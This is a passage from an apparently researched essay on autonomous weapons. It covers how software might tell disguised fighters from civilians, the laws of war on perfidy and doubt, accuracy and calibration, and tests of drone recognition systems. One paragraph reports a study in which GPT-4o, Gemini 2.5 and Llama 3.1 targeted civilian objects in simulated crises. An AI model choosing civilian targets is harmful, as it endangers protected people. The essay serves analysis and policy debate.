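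Jury can also defend herself by raising the standard. Suppose a school wants only families who already own at least 100 books, and parents would buy up to 40 more to secure a place. If the school demands 140, only families who started with at least 100 can reach that total. The school gets the right pupils, but honest families have had to buy books they did not want.

In the village, the same remedy would mean sparing only people who gave proof of being civilians that no fighter could fake. Those who could not, such as a confused old man or a woman who had lost her papers, would die. The treaty rule that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian puts the burden of proof on the attacker, so an army may not lawfully use the remedy that works for the school.

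Anticipating deception does help in less deadly settings. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming and allowed for substantial errors in their estimate of how hard it was for spammers to game the classifier. Armies can also keep their classifiers secret, which schools often cannot do. Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer the rule from its results. They accept, however, that some classifiers may perform well only while they are secret.

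*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner who, like an army, sees only the features people choose to present, never their real ones. Under a broad range of assumptions about how hard it is to disguise oneself, the learner's results over many rounds come close to those of the best single classifier in hindsight. But even that classifier may be a bad one, and the learner has to make mistakes to improve. In war those mistakes may kill people, and the army may never find out which of the dead were civilians.

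*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that software can sometimes learn a category from examples when nobody responds to it, but not once people change their features in response, even if the effort needed to change them follows a very simple rule. This is a worst-case result, and the paper also shows that learning becomes possible again when the problem has enough geometric structure. Nobody has shown whether recognizing combatants in a village at war has enough of that structure.

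The difficulty of disguise may also change over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a situation in which today's decisions affect how hard it will be to game the classifier tomorrow, and the designer does not know by how much. If a weapon killed 20 civilians in the village, the survivors might be more willing to lend fighters clothes and rooms, which would make disguise easier just as the army came to depend on seeing through it.

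### What the law asks of fighters

The law of war restricts disguise but does not forbid deception in general. The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (ICRC edition), a treaty that mostly concerns wars between states. Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A fighter commits perfidy if he leads an enemy to believe that the law protects the enemy, or obliges the enemy to protect someone else, and intends to betray that belief. The listed examples include pretending to be a civilian, to be wounded or to surrender.

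Ruses remain lawful. They mislead the enemy without exploiting his respect for protected people, and they include camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A soldier whose camouflage leads software to classify him as a bush has used a ruse. A soldier who dresses as a farmer, and whom software classifies as one, commits perfidy if he uses the deception to kill, but not if he only hides in those clothes without using them to harm anyone.

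Governments do not fully agree on the scope of the ban on perfidy. According to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, the US Department of Defense suggests that feigning protected status to capture an enemy may be lawful. It is also unclear whether a fighter can betray the confidence of an enemy who has left the decision to a machine. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare*, published by Articles of War, notes that few people have examined how deceiving military AI fits the rules on perfidy.

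Article 44(3) requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing to attack. The ICRC explains that they usually do this by wearing a clearly visible item of clothing. In situations where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, such as occupied territory and wars of national liberation, an armed combatant may go without a distinguishing mark if he carries his weapons openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for an attack. Wearing civilian clothes under these conditions is not perfidy. A combatant who fails to carry his weapons openly at those times loses the right to be a prisoner of war if captured, although he keeps equivalent protections.

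These rules do not require fighters to be recognisable at all times when the enemy may lawfully attack them. A soldier at home in ordinary clothes breaks no rule and is still a lawful target, but in a drone's images he looks like any other villager. Where the exception applies, a fighter may only have to show his rifle, even on his way to an attack. Disguise would therefore remain a problem for software even if every fighter obeyed the treaty.

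In wars within states, fighters also have less to gain from wearing a uniform. The legal status of combatant does not exist there, so a captured rebel has no right to be treated as a prisoner of war, and the government may try him for fighting even if he wore a uniform.

The 1,000 villagers did not choose the disguise and do not lose their legal protection because of it, though the fighters who hide among them may deserve part of the blame for what happens to them. Under Article 50(3), the presence of fighters does not deprive a population of its civilian character. If one side breaks the rules that protect civilians, for instance by using them as shields, Article 51(8) still requires the other side to meet its own obligations, including the duty to take precautions. An army that cannot find the 40 disguised fighters therefore gains no right to treat the other people in civilian dress as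 targets.

### The identification problem

Armies faced this difficulty long before drones. Irregular fighters and both sides' spies hide among civilians, which the political scientist Kalyvas calls the identification problem. It mainly hurts governments, because it is usually the weaker side that hides. Kalyvas cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 led to contact with insurgents. Terrain must explain part of that figure, since many insurgents hid in forest rather than among villagers. Money does not easily solve the problem either. In 1993 the British domestic intelligence service disclosed that it was spending 44 per cent of its budget on countering the IRA, which had around 600 fighters.

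Kalyvas gives two reasons why insurgents are hard to identify. First, they pass as civilians when they are not fighting. A Pakistani officer who served in Bangladesh described how a rebel could throw his gun into a field and start working like an innocent farmer. Second, the people around them do not expose them. Some do not know who the insurgents are, but more often they know and keep quiet out of sympathy or fear.

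If that is right, a fighter's neighbours often know who he is, but no sensor can detect what they know. Governments have done best when someone informed on the fighters. Between 1942 and 1944, according to Kalyvas, the French resistance lost more people through betrayal from within than through German action. By 1983 Afghanistan's communist government had placed 1,300 agents in insurgent units. This history supports those defenders of autonomous weapons who say that intelligence should come before the machine.

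An army can lose that help by killing the wrong people. Kalyvas (2004), in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, argues that indiscriminate violence, which selects victims by group rather than by what they have done, is counterproductive under quite common conditions. Attacking everyone in civilian dress would be an extreme case. Villagers might see little difference between that and a weapon that repeatedly killed five civilians for each disguised fighter, even if its designers never intended to harm civilians.

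### Whether more information can restore the difference

The limit applies to a particular set of data, so an army can try to escape it by collecting other data. A radar that detects rifles under coats would distinguish an armed fighter from an unarmed farmer when a camera could not. Suppose it finds rifles on 30 of the 40 disguised fighters. If no civilian in the village carries a gun, a detected rifle is strong evidence that someone is a fighter. If one civilian in twenty carries one for protection, the radar also flags 50 civilians. Fighters can respond by hiding their rifles elsewhere until they need them. Extra sensors therefore help most where civilians are rarely armed and fighters have to keep their weapons close.

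Longer observation helps if a fighter must eventually do something civilians seldom do. Suppose each disguised fighter visits an arms store on one day in ten, and a civilian does something that looks the same on one day in 1,000. If the software flags anyone seen doing this on at least two days out of 30, it will catch about 33 of the 40 fighters and, on average, flag fewer than one of the 1,000 civilians. This is far better than any single image could do, and it is the best reply to the argument from disguise.

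The calculation treats the days as independent, but a shepherd whose path runs past the store will go there every morning. For the method to work, the system must also follow more than a thousand people for a month without confusing one with another, and the fighters must not find out, or they will send someone else to the store. Behaviour can also stay ambiguous however long anyone watches. Kalyvas repeats an account of Vietnamese villagers who might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next day, watched each time by the side in charge. Both sides then reported that at least nine in ten of the villagers supported them.

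A small drone cannot stay in the air for a month, so other surveillance would have to gather this evidence. An army that has spent 30 days establishing who a man is can usually spare a few more minutes for an officer to review the case. So the need for speed is a weak reason to leave the decision to the weapon in the situations where observation works best.

Biometric identification, which recognises people by their faces, eyes or way of walking, can work even when fighters dress as civilians. But it only establishes who someone is, so an army still needs a list of the people it may attack. Suppose that the list has 500 names, including 20 of the village's 40 disguised fighters, and that the software wrongly matches two different faces once in 100,000 comparisons. Checking 1,000 civilians against the list takes 500,000 comparisons and produces about five false matches. If the software recognises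 all 20 listed fighters, it does much better than the behavioural cue, but it cannot find the other 20.

Biometrics can distinguish disguised fighters from civilians where an army has a reliable and recent list, for example of former prisoners who have returned to their units. But any mistake in the list carries over to the result. A perfect match would have confirmed that Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief, was the man on the American watch list, but it would not have shown whether he belonged to al-Qaeda. A match also cannot show that a listed fighter has since left his group.

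## How much doubt law and ethics allow before an attack

No sensor, informant or list of names can remove all doubt about who is a fighter, so an army has to decide how much doubt it can accept and still attack. The treaties set no figure. They require an army to treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt and to do everything feasible to check its targets, and courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. These standards are not enough for an autonomous weapon, because someone has to set the amount of doubt it will accept as a number.

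### The rule on doubt

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I provides that if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, explain in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the negotiators changed "presumed" in an earlier draft to "considered" to avoid confusion with another article, under which a captor must presume that certain captives are prisoners of war until a tribunal decides. Several delegations also wanted a rule that soldiers could understand more easily. Soldiers usually must apply it quickly, and few have any training in legal presumptions.

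The rule applies only when there is doubt, and a soldier under fire from men in enemy uniform has none. Governments and scholars disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty requires planners to seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of targeting law, and a co-author have objected that slight doubt almost always exists where insurgents hide among civilians. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) lists the looser standards that governments have adopted.

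| Country | How sure an attacker must be |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
| Norway | It must be more likely than not that the target is lawful |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, which "mere speculation" cannot support |

Officers might disagree about whether a 20 per cent chance that a man is a civilian is substantial. Only Norway's standard corresponds to a number, a chance above 50 per cent that the man is not a civilian. Taken alone, this standard would let a commander attack a hundred men knowing that nearly half were probably civilians. But as Articles of War notes, the Norwegian manual also instructs him to weigh the doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of holding back.

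The United States, which has not ratified the treaty, used to reject the rule. The 2015 first edition of the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, contained no presumption of civilian status. The department argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The second concern has some basis, but fighters gain from disguise under any rule that protects civilians, so the same objection would apply to the principle of distinction.

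In July 2023 the department reversed its position, and commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. According to a footnote, this does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat. Nasu and Watts object that the new wording goes further than the treaty because it applies even when there is no doubt. They ask whether a soldier may still aim a weapon before overcoming the presumption. Voss (2023) found in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* that the revision created confusion about how to carry it out.

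Targeting software would fit the revised manual in one respect, since it does not attack anyone who scores below the threshold. But the word "indicates" does not specify where the threshold should be.

In May 2013 the Obama administration adopted the strictest American standard, a policy that went beyond the law, for strikes on suspected terrorists outside areas of active hostilities. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be killed or injured. It gave no percentage either. If near certainty meant 99 per cent, the software in the city described earlier could wrongly flag no more than about 1 civilian in 10,000 to meet the standard, and that limit covers only mistaken identity, not harm to bystanders.

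### Why no treaty gives a percentage

The negotiators deliberately left open how much doubt an attacker may have. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. One of the ICRC's drafts would have required them to ensure that it was. Sari reports that Britain considered this duty absolute and unrealistic, and that Belgium described the softer version as an obligation of means rather than results. The ICRC told the conference that it had proposed flexible wording so that each country could make the rule more precise for its own forces.

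A percentage of correct results would therefore not measure whether an army complied with Article 57. An army can kill a civilian without breaking the rule if it did everything feasible to check the target, and it can break the rule while killing only fighters if it fired without checking.

The right level of certainty also depends on what is at stake, as the break-even formula given earlier implies. Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that the certainty required depends on how the military advantage compares with the risk of a mistake. The legal philosopher Adil Haque defended a similar idea in *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012). Sari agrees with them and thinks the search for one fixed threshold is misguided.

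A sliding scale without a lower limit would let a valuable enough attack justify killing someone who was probably a civilian. Norway's standard makes most sense as that lower limit, requiring that the target be more likely lawful than not, however important the attack is.

Soldiers also have no measured probabilities to compare with a legal figure. A sentry who is "fairly sure" could mean 70 per cent or 95. Software does produce a number, so whoever sets its threshold has to specify the level of certainty that the negotiators left vague. One advantage is that an inspector can examine a threshold of 0.95 and the tests behind it, which is not possible with a sentry's hunch. However, if the law requires more certainty about a sleeping man than about one who is attacking, a weapon with a single threshold will be too lax for the sleeping man or too strict for the attacker. Engineers could give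 it several thresholds, but the weapon would then have to recognise which one applied.

### What an army has to check, and who can do it

Sari divides verification into four tasks. An army must gather information, assess how reliable it is, decide what it means in law, and confirm that the person it is about to attack is the one the information is about. The last task matters because the duty applies to particular people and objects. An army may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. When a Yugoslav general stood trial for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence behind each claimed military target and found none. Norway's manual requires soldiers to identify a man again if they lose sight of him.

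With an autonomous weapon, nobody can complete the last task before launch, because the weapon has not yet found anyone. The ICRC nevertheless holds that people must make every legal determination, which they would have to do by the time they activate the weapon. Sari replies that this would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. The alternative is to accept that a machine may do part of the checking. A weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level would then be applying the rule on doubt, and the remaining question would be whether a reasonable commander would accept that level.

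A low confidence score is different from doubt. Software can score a civilian as very likely to be a combatant in conditions it has never encountered, and the score will not show that the conditions are new. A soldier in an unfamiliar place can at least suspect that the signs he usually relies on are misleading.

People must also check targets themselves when this is feasible and they would be more reliable than the machine, all else being equal. Sari adds that this duty no longer applies if the delay would remove nearly all of the attack's benefit to the army. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports that the 2023 revision added a section on feasible precautions, the first listed being to review how accurate and reliable the information about a target is.

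Earlier decisions about money and staff partly determine what is feasible. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026), US Central Command asked in early 2025 to keep its 16 civilian-protection staff and warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left only a handful of people in the programme, though he may now partly revive it. If feasibility depended only on the resources at hand, a government could reduce its legal duty by dismissing the people who check targets. Sari cites one scholar, Kimberley Trapp, who argues that states must improve their ability to gather information as far as their resources allow.

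Courts judge an attacker by the information reasonably available when he decided, whatever came to light later. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general who devastated part of northern Norway because he mistakenly believed Soviet troops were about to follow him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because, given what he knew, he could honestly have thought the destruction was necessary. An expert manual on air and missile warfare sets a similar test for doubt, which is whether it would have made a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hold his fire.

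In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Nathan Wood applies this to wounded soldiers. An infantryman in a trench can hear a wounded man scream, while the pilot of a fast jet cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. But a commander must also choose, as far as is feasible, the means of attack that will do civilians the least harm, so a drone's poor camera does not excuse him if he had a drone with a better one.

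### Fewer errors than a soldier

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that a military robot would be good enough if it broke the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, even if it were not perfect. He expects this to be achievable because a robot has no need to protect itself, feels neither fear nor anger, and can quickly combine information from many sensors. If he is right, an army that insists on using soldiers will kill civilians who would have survived if it had used robots. Soldiers make enough mistakes for this to be a serious argument.

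The number of people killed by mistake depends on both the error rate and the number of attacks. If each attack kills one person, a machine that makes half as many errors per attack as soldiers do but carries out ten times as many attacks would kill five times as many people by mistake.

| | Soldiers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of attacks that kill a civilian by mistake | 10% | 5% |
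| Civilians killed | 10 | 50 |
| Fighters killed | 90 | 950 |
| Civilians killed per 100 fighters | 11 | 5 |

The machine kills five times as many civilians as the soldiers do. With half their error rate, it would kill fewer only if it made fewer than twice as many attacks.

Arkin's supporters can point to the last two rows. The machine kills more than ten times as many fighters, and less than half as many civilians per fighter. If the army had to defeat all 950 fighters anyway, soldiers would have needed about 1,056 attacks and would have killed about 106 civilians, so the machine saves about 56 lives. But if the army would otherwise have left the other 860 fighters alone, the machine has killed 40 more civilians, and whether that is justified depends on what those fighters would have done.

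When attacks are cheap, an army is more likely to carry them out on weaker evidence. An army with few weapons will tend to use them on its most important targets and those it has the best evidence about. With many weapons, it can go on to minor figures it knows less about. If the machine's error rate were 5 per cent in its first 100 attacks and 10 per cent in the next 900, it would kill 95 civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, but it would not necessarily stop this because it applies to each attack separately.

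Machines and soldiers also have to be compared in similar places, because the same software endangers far more civilians in a city than at the front. If an army sent its machines to the front and its soldiers into the city, the machines would have the better record even if they were worse at telling civilians from combatants.

### Whether a mistaken target makes the attack unlawful

Wood thinks that critics of autonomous weapons misread the principle of distinction. He argues that it forbids armies to direct attacks at civilians but does not require weapons to be free from error. Rifles and bombs cannot tell combatants from civilians, and nobody calls them unlawful for that reason.

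Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. He assumes that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers, whose uniforms it recognises, and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful and that using the bomb instead would be illegal, because the law requires the less harmful means.

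What a commander must check beforehand depends largely on what counts as the attack. If he attacks the building when he switches on the drone, a cleaner it shoots is an incidental casualty, like those the bomb would have killed. If each shot is an attack, the cleaner was the target, and someone should have checked the cleaner's status first. Lawyers disagree. Sari reads Article 57 as tying the duty to check to the specific person, which favours treating each shot as an attack. Wood replies that a machine cannot attack anyone, because it only executes a process for the person who deployed it. Wood's view makes the commander responsible for the cleaner's death, but doesn't settle what he had to check beforehand.

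The example also depends on the building being a lawful target in itself, which an army may destroy even with some civilians inside. In the village with 40 disguised fighters, the army has no such building to attack and may target only particular people. A villager whom the drone mistakes for a fighter is therefore attacked as a target rather than as a bystander. The result would change in the city too if soldiers could storm the headquarters at an acceptable risk and spare the cleaners.

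Wood's comparison with other weapons is strongest for artillery, whose crews seldom see the people they kill. It is weaker for rifles because, although a rifle has no means of distinguishing a soldier from a cleaner, the person holding it can do so and does just before firing. So the fair comparison is between a soldier with a rifle and a commander with a drone.

### Judgement and surrender

Elliot Winter, a legal scholar, argued in 2020 that judgement is harder for machines than recognition. Wood cites Winter's article as evidence that machines can already recognise uniforms, but recognising a rifle does not show whether its owner is guarding his goats or waiting in ambush.

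Wood answers that soldiers often cannot tell either, and that they should then hold their fire until the person takes part in the fighting. A machine could follow the same rule by looking for people who point weapons at its own side or at civilians. A cautiously programmed machine would treat everyone else as a civilian, including many lookouts and people carrying supplies whom the law would allow it to attack. This removes much of the need for judgement, but it means treating many fighters as civilians. Some judgement is still needed, since a shopkeeper may also point a gun at soldiers he mistakes for robbers.

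Proportionality is harder to reduce to a recognition task. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage as the rule requires. A weapon could avoid this judgment by breaking off the attack whenever civilians were near, but it would be much less useful and would still have to detect them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the problem of surrender in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). His claim is narrower than the one critics of autonomous weapons often make. He accepts that an army may use a weapon that cannot recognise surrender if its targets have little time to surrender between launch and impact, as with a missile. He objects to weapons that operate for long periods without this ability, because people have time to surrender and the weapon may kill them anyway.

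Wood points out that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so an attacker does not have to guess at unexpressed intentions. Machines can learn to recognise raised hands and a dropped rifle, and he says some existing systems already do. This covers the common gestures but not every signal people use. The law also protects a wounded man who cannot make any gesture, provided an attacker ought to recognise that he cannot defend himself. Wood expects better cameras to help machines recognise this, and accepts that until then a weapon's limits may rule out some uses of it.

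### What better accuracy could answer

Critics of autonomous weapons often treat three complaints as one: that the weapons will kill too many civilians, that they wrong each person they kill on statistical grounds, and that no machine should kill people at all. Someone can accept one complaint and reject the others.

Better accuracy reduces the number of civilians killed, provided attacks do not increase faster than the error rate falls. This complaint is about quantities, so tests and casualty records could in principle settle it.

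The objection to relying on statistics is harder to answer. Suppose that 99 of the 100 men in a camp are fighters and the other is a cook from a nearby village. A soldier who shoots one of them at random has a 99 per cent chance of hitting a fighter. Many people would still think this worse than shooting a man because a witness who is right 99 per cent of the time says he just fired a mortar. The probabilities are equal, but only the witness's evidence is about what the man did. The law partly reflects this view. According to Sari, the American manual does not accept that being a man of military age is enough to make someone a target, and Israel's Supreme Court has required "most thoroughly verified" information about the identity and activity of a civilian said to be taking part in hostilities.

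In the traditional philosophical account, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she is justified in believing it. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies this account to a soldier who must decide whether someone is a civilian. If she decides that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him, she may be right, but only by luck, since the charity treats fighters too.

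A justified belief can be true only by luck. In another of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank relies on a data feed that has always been accurate. It shows civilians in front of the building she is about to shell. The enemy has planted these images to stop her firing, but real civilians happen to be walking past. Her belief is true and justified, but she would have held it even if the street had been empty. Devitt considers a stricter test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which also requires that she would not have believed there were civilians if there had been none.

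Applied to a weapon, Nozick's test is whether it would still have classified a man as a fighter if he had been a civilian. Software that relies on age and location often would, since a civilian of the same age in the same place would get the same score, but software that waits until someone fires a mortar usually would not. Better accuracy therefore answers this complaint only if it comes from evidence about what the person is doing. The difference is one of degree because, as defenders of autonomous weapons can point out, all evidence depends on generalisations, including the soldier's assumption that people who fire mortars are fighters. But a system that relies on someone's conduct still gives him a way to avoid becoming a target.

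Better accuracy could not answer the objection that machines should not kill people. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) about a little girl herding goats in Afghanistan, who circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her. An autonomous weapon might lawfully have shot her, and a more accurate one would have been more likely to classify her as a target. Arkin's supporters can fairly answer that soldiers also kill out of anger or fear, which a machine would not do.

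Sparrow's more general reason, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), is that killing by autonomous weapon fails to respect the enemy's humanity. He concedes that the strongest version of his argument requires the robot itself to be the killer. If the robot is only a means by which people kill, as Wood maintains, the objection depends on conventions about what respect for an enemy requires. Sparrow thinks these conventions are still enough to justify a ban.

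## Tests of machine recognition and of the people who check it

Most published tests of military recognition software measure whether it can find people, vehicles or weapons in an image, and few measure whether it can tell fighters from civilians. Even at finding people and objects, the software often scores low when the images come from drones. Armies may have better software and keep its test results secret. In experiments, volunteers have often abandoned their own judgement when a machine gave a different answer, so a person who confirms each target may miss the software's mistakes.

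### Finding people from the air

Detection software draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a label and a score. Testers compare these boxes with ones that people have drawn. A detection usually counts as correct if the label matches and the overlap between the two boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. A box of the right size still passes if it is a third of its width too far to the left. The usual measure is average precision, which is the software's precision averaged over all levels of sensitivity from 0 to 100 per cent. Precision counts as zero at levels the software never reaches. Software that found everything without a false alarm would score 100 per cent.

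*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The frames contained 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles, and had never been public, so the detectors' developers could not have trained on them. The best detector had an average precision of 29.3 per cent. On a stricter measure, which requires a detector's boxes to match the labelled boxes more closely, every detector without extra training scored at least 58 per cent on people who appeared large in the image. None scored above 10 per cent on small objects (less than about 32 by 32 pixels) seen from the air.

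These scores probably understate what an army could achieve. The developers had trained the detectors on civilian images, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Some detections also scored lower because the box drawn around a tank left out its barrel, which hardly matters to someone who only needs to know that a tank is there.

But even a perfect score would not have shown that the software could tell a fighter from a civilian, because the test put all people in a single class. It also put civilian cars in the same class as tanks. Liezenga and colleagues accept that a human operator would have to judge whether a detected person or vehicle was a threat.

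Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained and tested a small, fast detector on 1,700 drone images. One of the seven classes was soldiers, and the others were vehicles and equipment such as tanks and radars. Average precision across the classes ranged from 60 to 70 per cent on four altered versions of the images, which imitated night vision, thermal cameras, light fog and black-and-white film.

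Shuvo and colleagues made their thermal images by turning ordinary photographs grey and recolouring them by brightness, so the images contained no information about heat and a white wall could look as hot as an engine. The detector scored 68 per cent on these images and 60 per cent on the plain grey ones, although recolouring a grey image adds no information. The difference must come from the processing or the training, so the test provides little evidence of how the software would perform at night.

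None of the software's seven classes was for civilians. Labelling a farmer as a soldier would count as a false alarm, but the results don't give the number of civilians in the pictures, so nobody can calculate the specificity from them. On the imitation thermal images, where precision was highest, a quarter of detections were wrong and the software missed 38 per cent of the objects. Precision would probably be lower in use, because the test images showed military scenes and much of what a patrolling drone films contains no soldiers.

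Researchers have built datasets with a separate class for civilian vehicles. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of how to detect tampering with training data, uses 1,456 images with labels for civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, but none for people.

### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, so they could in principle report what a person is doing as well as where he is. *BEDI* (2025) found that such models generally interpreted drone images poorly, though their performance varied widely. On one task about the relative positions of objects, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82 per cent and an open model, MiniCPM-V 2.6, scored less than 1 per cent. Google has since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro several times, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

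*Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and larger benchmark, with 20,000 human-reviewed test items. Its 11 tasks cover perception, understanding and reasoning, and some require a model to combine several images or viewpoints. Models with better perception also tended to reason better. This matters for targeting because a model that fails to detect a small rifle cannot infer what its owner means to do with it. But the benchmark measures how well models interpret drone scenes, so a good score would not show that a model could decide who may lawfully be attacked.

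In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, a study of military vehicles, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2025) report that large vision-language models can recognise unfamiliar kinds of object but struggle to locate them in an image. The team therefore combined the models with ordinary detection software, which is better at locating objects.

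A system that recognises civilian objects may still select them as targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in 90 simulated crises. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Nobody had adapted the models for military use. An army could add rules that block such targets, but those rules would depend on correct recognition.

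### From a rifle to a lawful target

The cautious weapon described earlier, which attacks only people who point weapons at its own side or at civilians, would have to detect weapons reliably. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) states that no public model is robust enough for general weapon detection in surveillance footage. The researchers trained their own model, which puts guns, knives and blunt objects in a single class. They included pictures of other hand-held objects so that the model would learn to ignore them. This should reduce mistakes such as taking a mop for a rifle, but the model would still correctly detect a knife in the hand of a butcher who threatens no one.

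*Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) also uses how a person is standing. It leaves telling aggressors from victims to future work, and suggests that later versions could use more detail, such as the gun's orientation, to judge whether a pose is threatening. A soldier would need to make both judgements before firing.

Finding a person, detecting his rifle and reading his posture are separate steps, and each can fail. If software gets each step right for 90 per cent of the fighters who are about to shoot, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right for only 73 per cent of them. Requiring all three removes many false alarms, but it does not protect a civilian who is pointing a gun, such as a shopkeeper who mistakes soldiers for robbers.

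Recognising people who are out of the fight is harder still, because most of them carry no protective sign. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that autonomous weapons should recognise them by surrender, wounds or the absence of weapons, and should distinguish them from soldiers waiting in ambush. A wounded man and a sniper may both be lying still behind a wall. Devitt and colleagues think such problems may be difficult but are not impossible. Their example is a standard detector that finds the red crosses on a field hospital's tents and trucks. This is one of the easy cases, because the emblem is meant to be visible and looks much the same everywhere.

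### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a mismatch between a system's training and test data and the conditions in which it operates. A widely cited example comes from Maven, software that the US Army uses to find military objects in images. According to press reports from 2024, soldiers identified tanks correctly about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures are unconfirmed, and they concern tanks, which are larger and more distinctive than people.

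Snow changes the background and can cover the edges and markings that the software relies on. If most training images showed dark tanks on green or brown ground, the software may have learned to depend partly on that contrast. Developers can add snowy images, but they also have to anticipate other unfamiliar conditions. Snow makes tanks harder for soldiers to recognise too, so a fair comparison would also need the soldiers' score in snow. None of the newer tests described above compared software with soldiers.

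Liezenga and colleagues' results show a similar effect under better-documented conditions. They trained their detectors further on drone footage of Chinese cities. For one detector, YOLO11, this raised average precision from 13.3 to 18.8 per cent on aerial images but cut it from 26.7 to 10.6 per cent on images taken from the ground. The test cannot isolate the effect of snow, because all the ground images were taken in snowy conditions in Norway and all the aerial ones in France.

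Armies often have few pictures they can use to prepare for such changes. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), which treats camouflage as another form of distribution shift, used 24 real training images for each of 15 kinds of military vehicle. Its test images of camouflaged vehicles covered only seven of those kinds.

The meaning of what a camera records can also change while its appearance stays the same. Jimena Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who has advised the United Nations on AI, writes in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) that if fighters misused one ambulance, software might start to treat all ambulances as targets. She cites no test in which this happened, and it could happen only if the software learned from the incident.

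### Scores that claim too much

A system is well calibrated if a score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right. In an unconfirmed case reported in 2021, a US Air Force target-recognition tool was said to be right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. A well-calibrated tool would have been right about 90 per cent of the time at that level of confidence.

Such overconfidence can be more dangerous than low accuracy. If a weapon's recognition tool were right 25 per cent of the time and gave a score of 0.25, the score would fall below any sensible threshold and the weapon would not fire. Suppose instead that the weapon had the Air Force tool's reported fault when classifying people. A commander who considered a civilian's death eight times as bad as a fighter's escape would require a probability of at least 89 per cent, by the break-even formula given earlier.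 A score of 0.9 would meet that requirement, yet 75 of every 100 people the weapon attacked at that score would be civilians.

A change in the base rate alone can also make scores misleading. Suppose developers calibrate software on a test set in which half the people are fighters. A score of 0.9 then means that the image is nine times as likely to come from a fighter as from a civilian. In the city where one person in a hundred is a fighter, the odds that someone is a fighter are 1 to 99 before anyone sees the image. Multiplying those odds by nine gives 9 to 99, so the software would still display 0.9 when the chance that the person is a fighter is about 8 per cent.

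Engineers can correct the score if they know the new base rate, but in a war they can usually only estimate it. Good calibration is also not enough by itself, because software that gave everyone in the city a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell anyone apart. Neither Liezenga and colleagues nor Shuvo and colleagues measured calibration, so their results cannot show how far a commander could rely on the scores.

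### When a machine disagrees with a person

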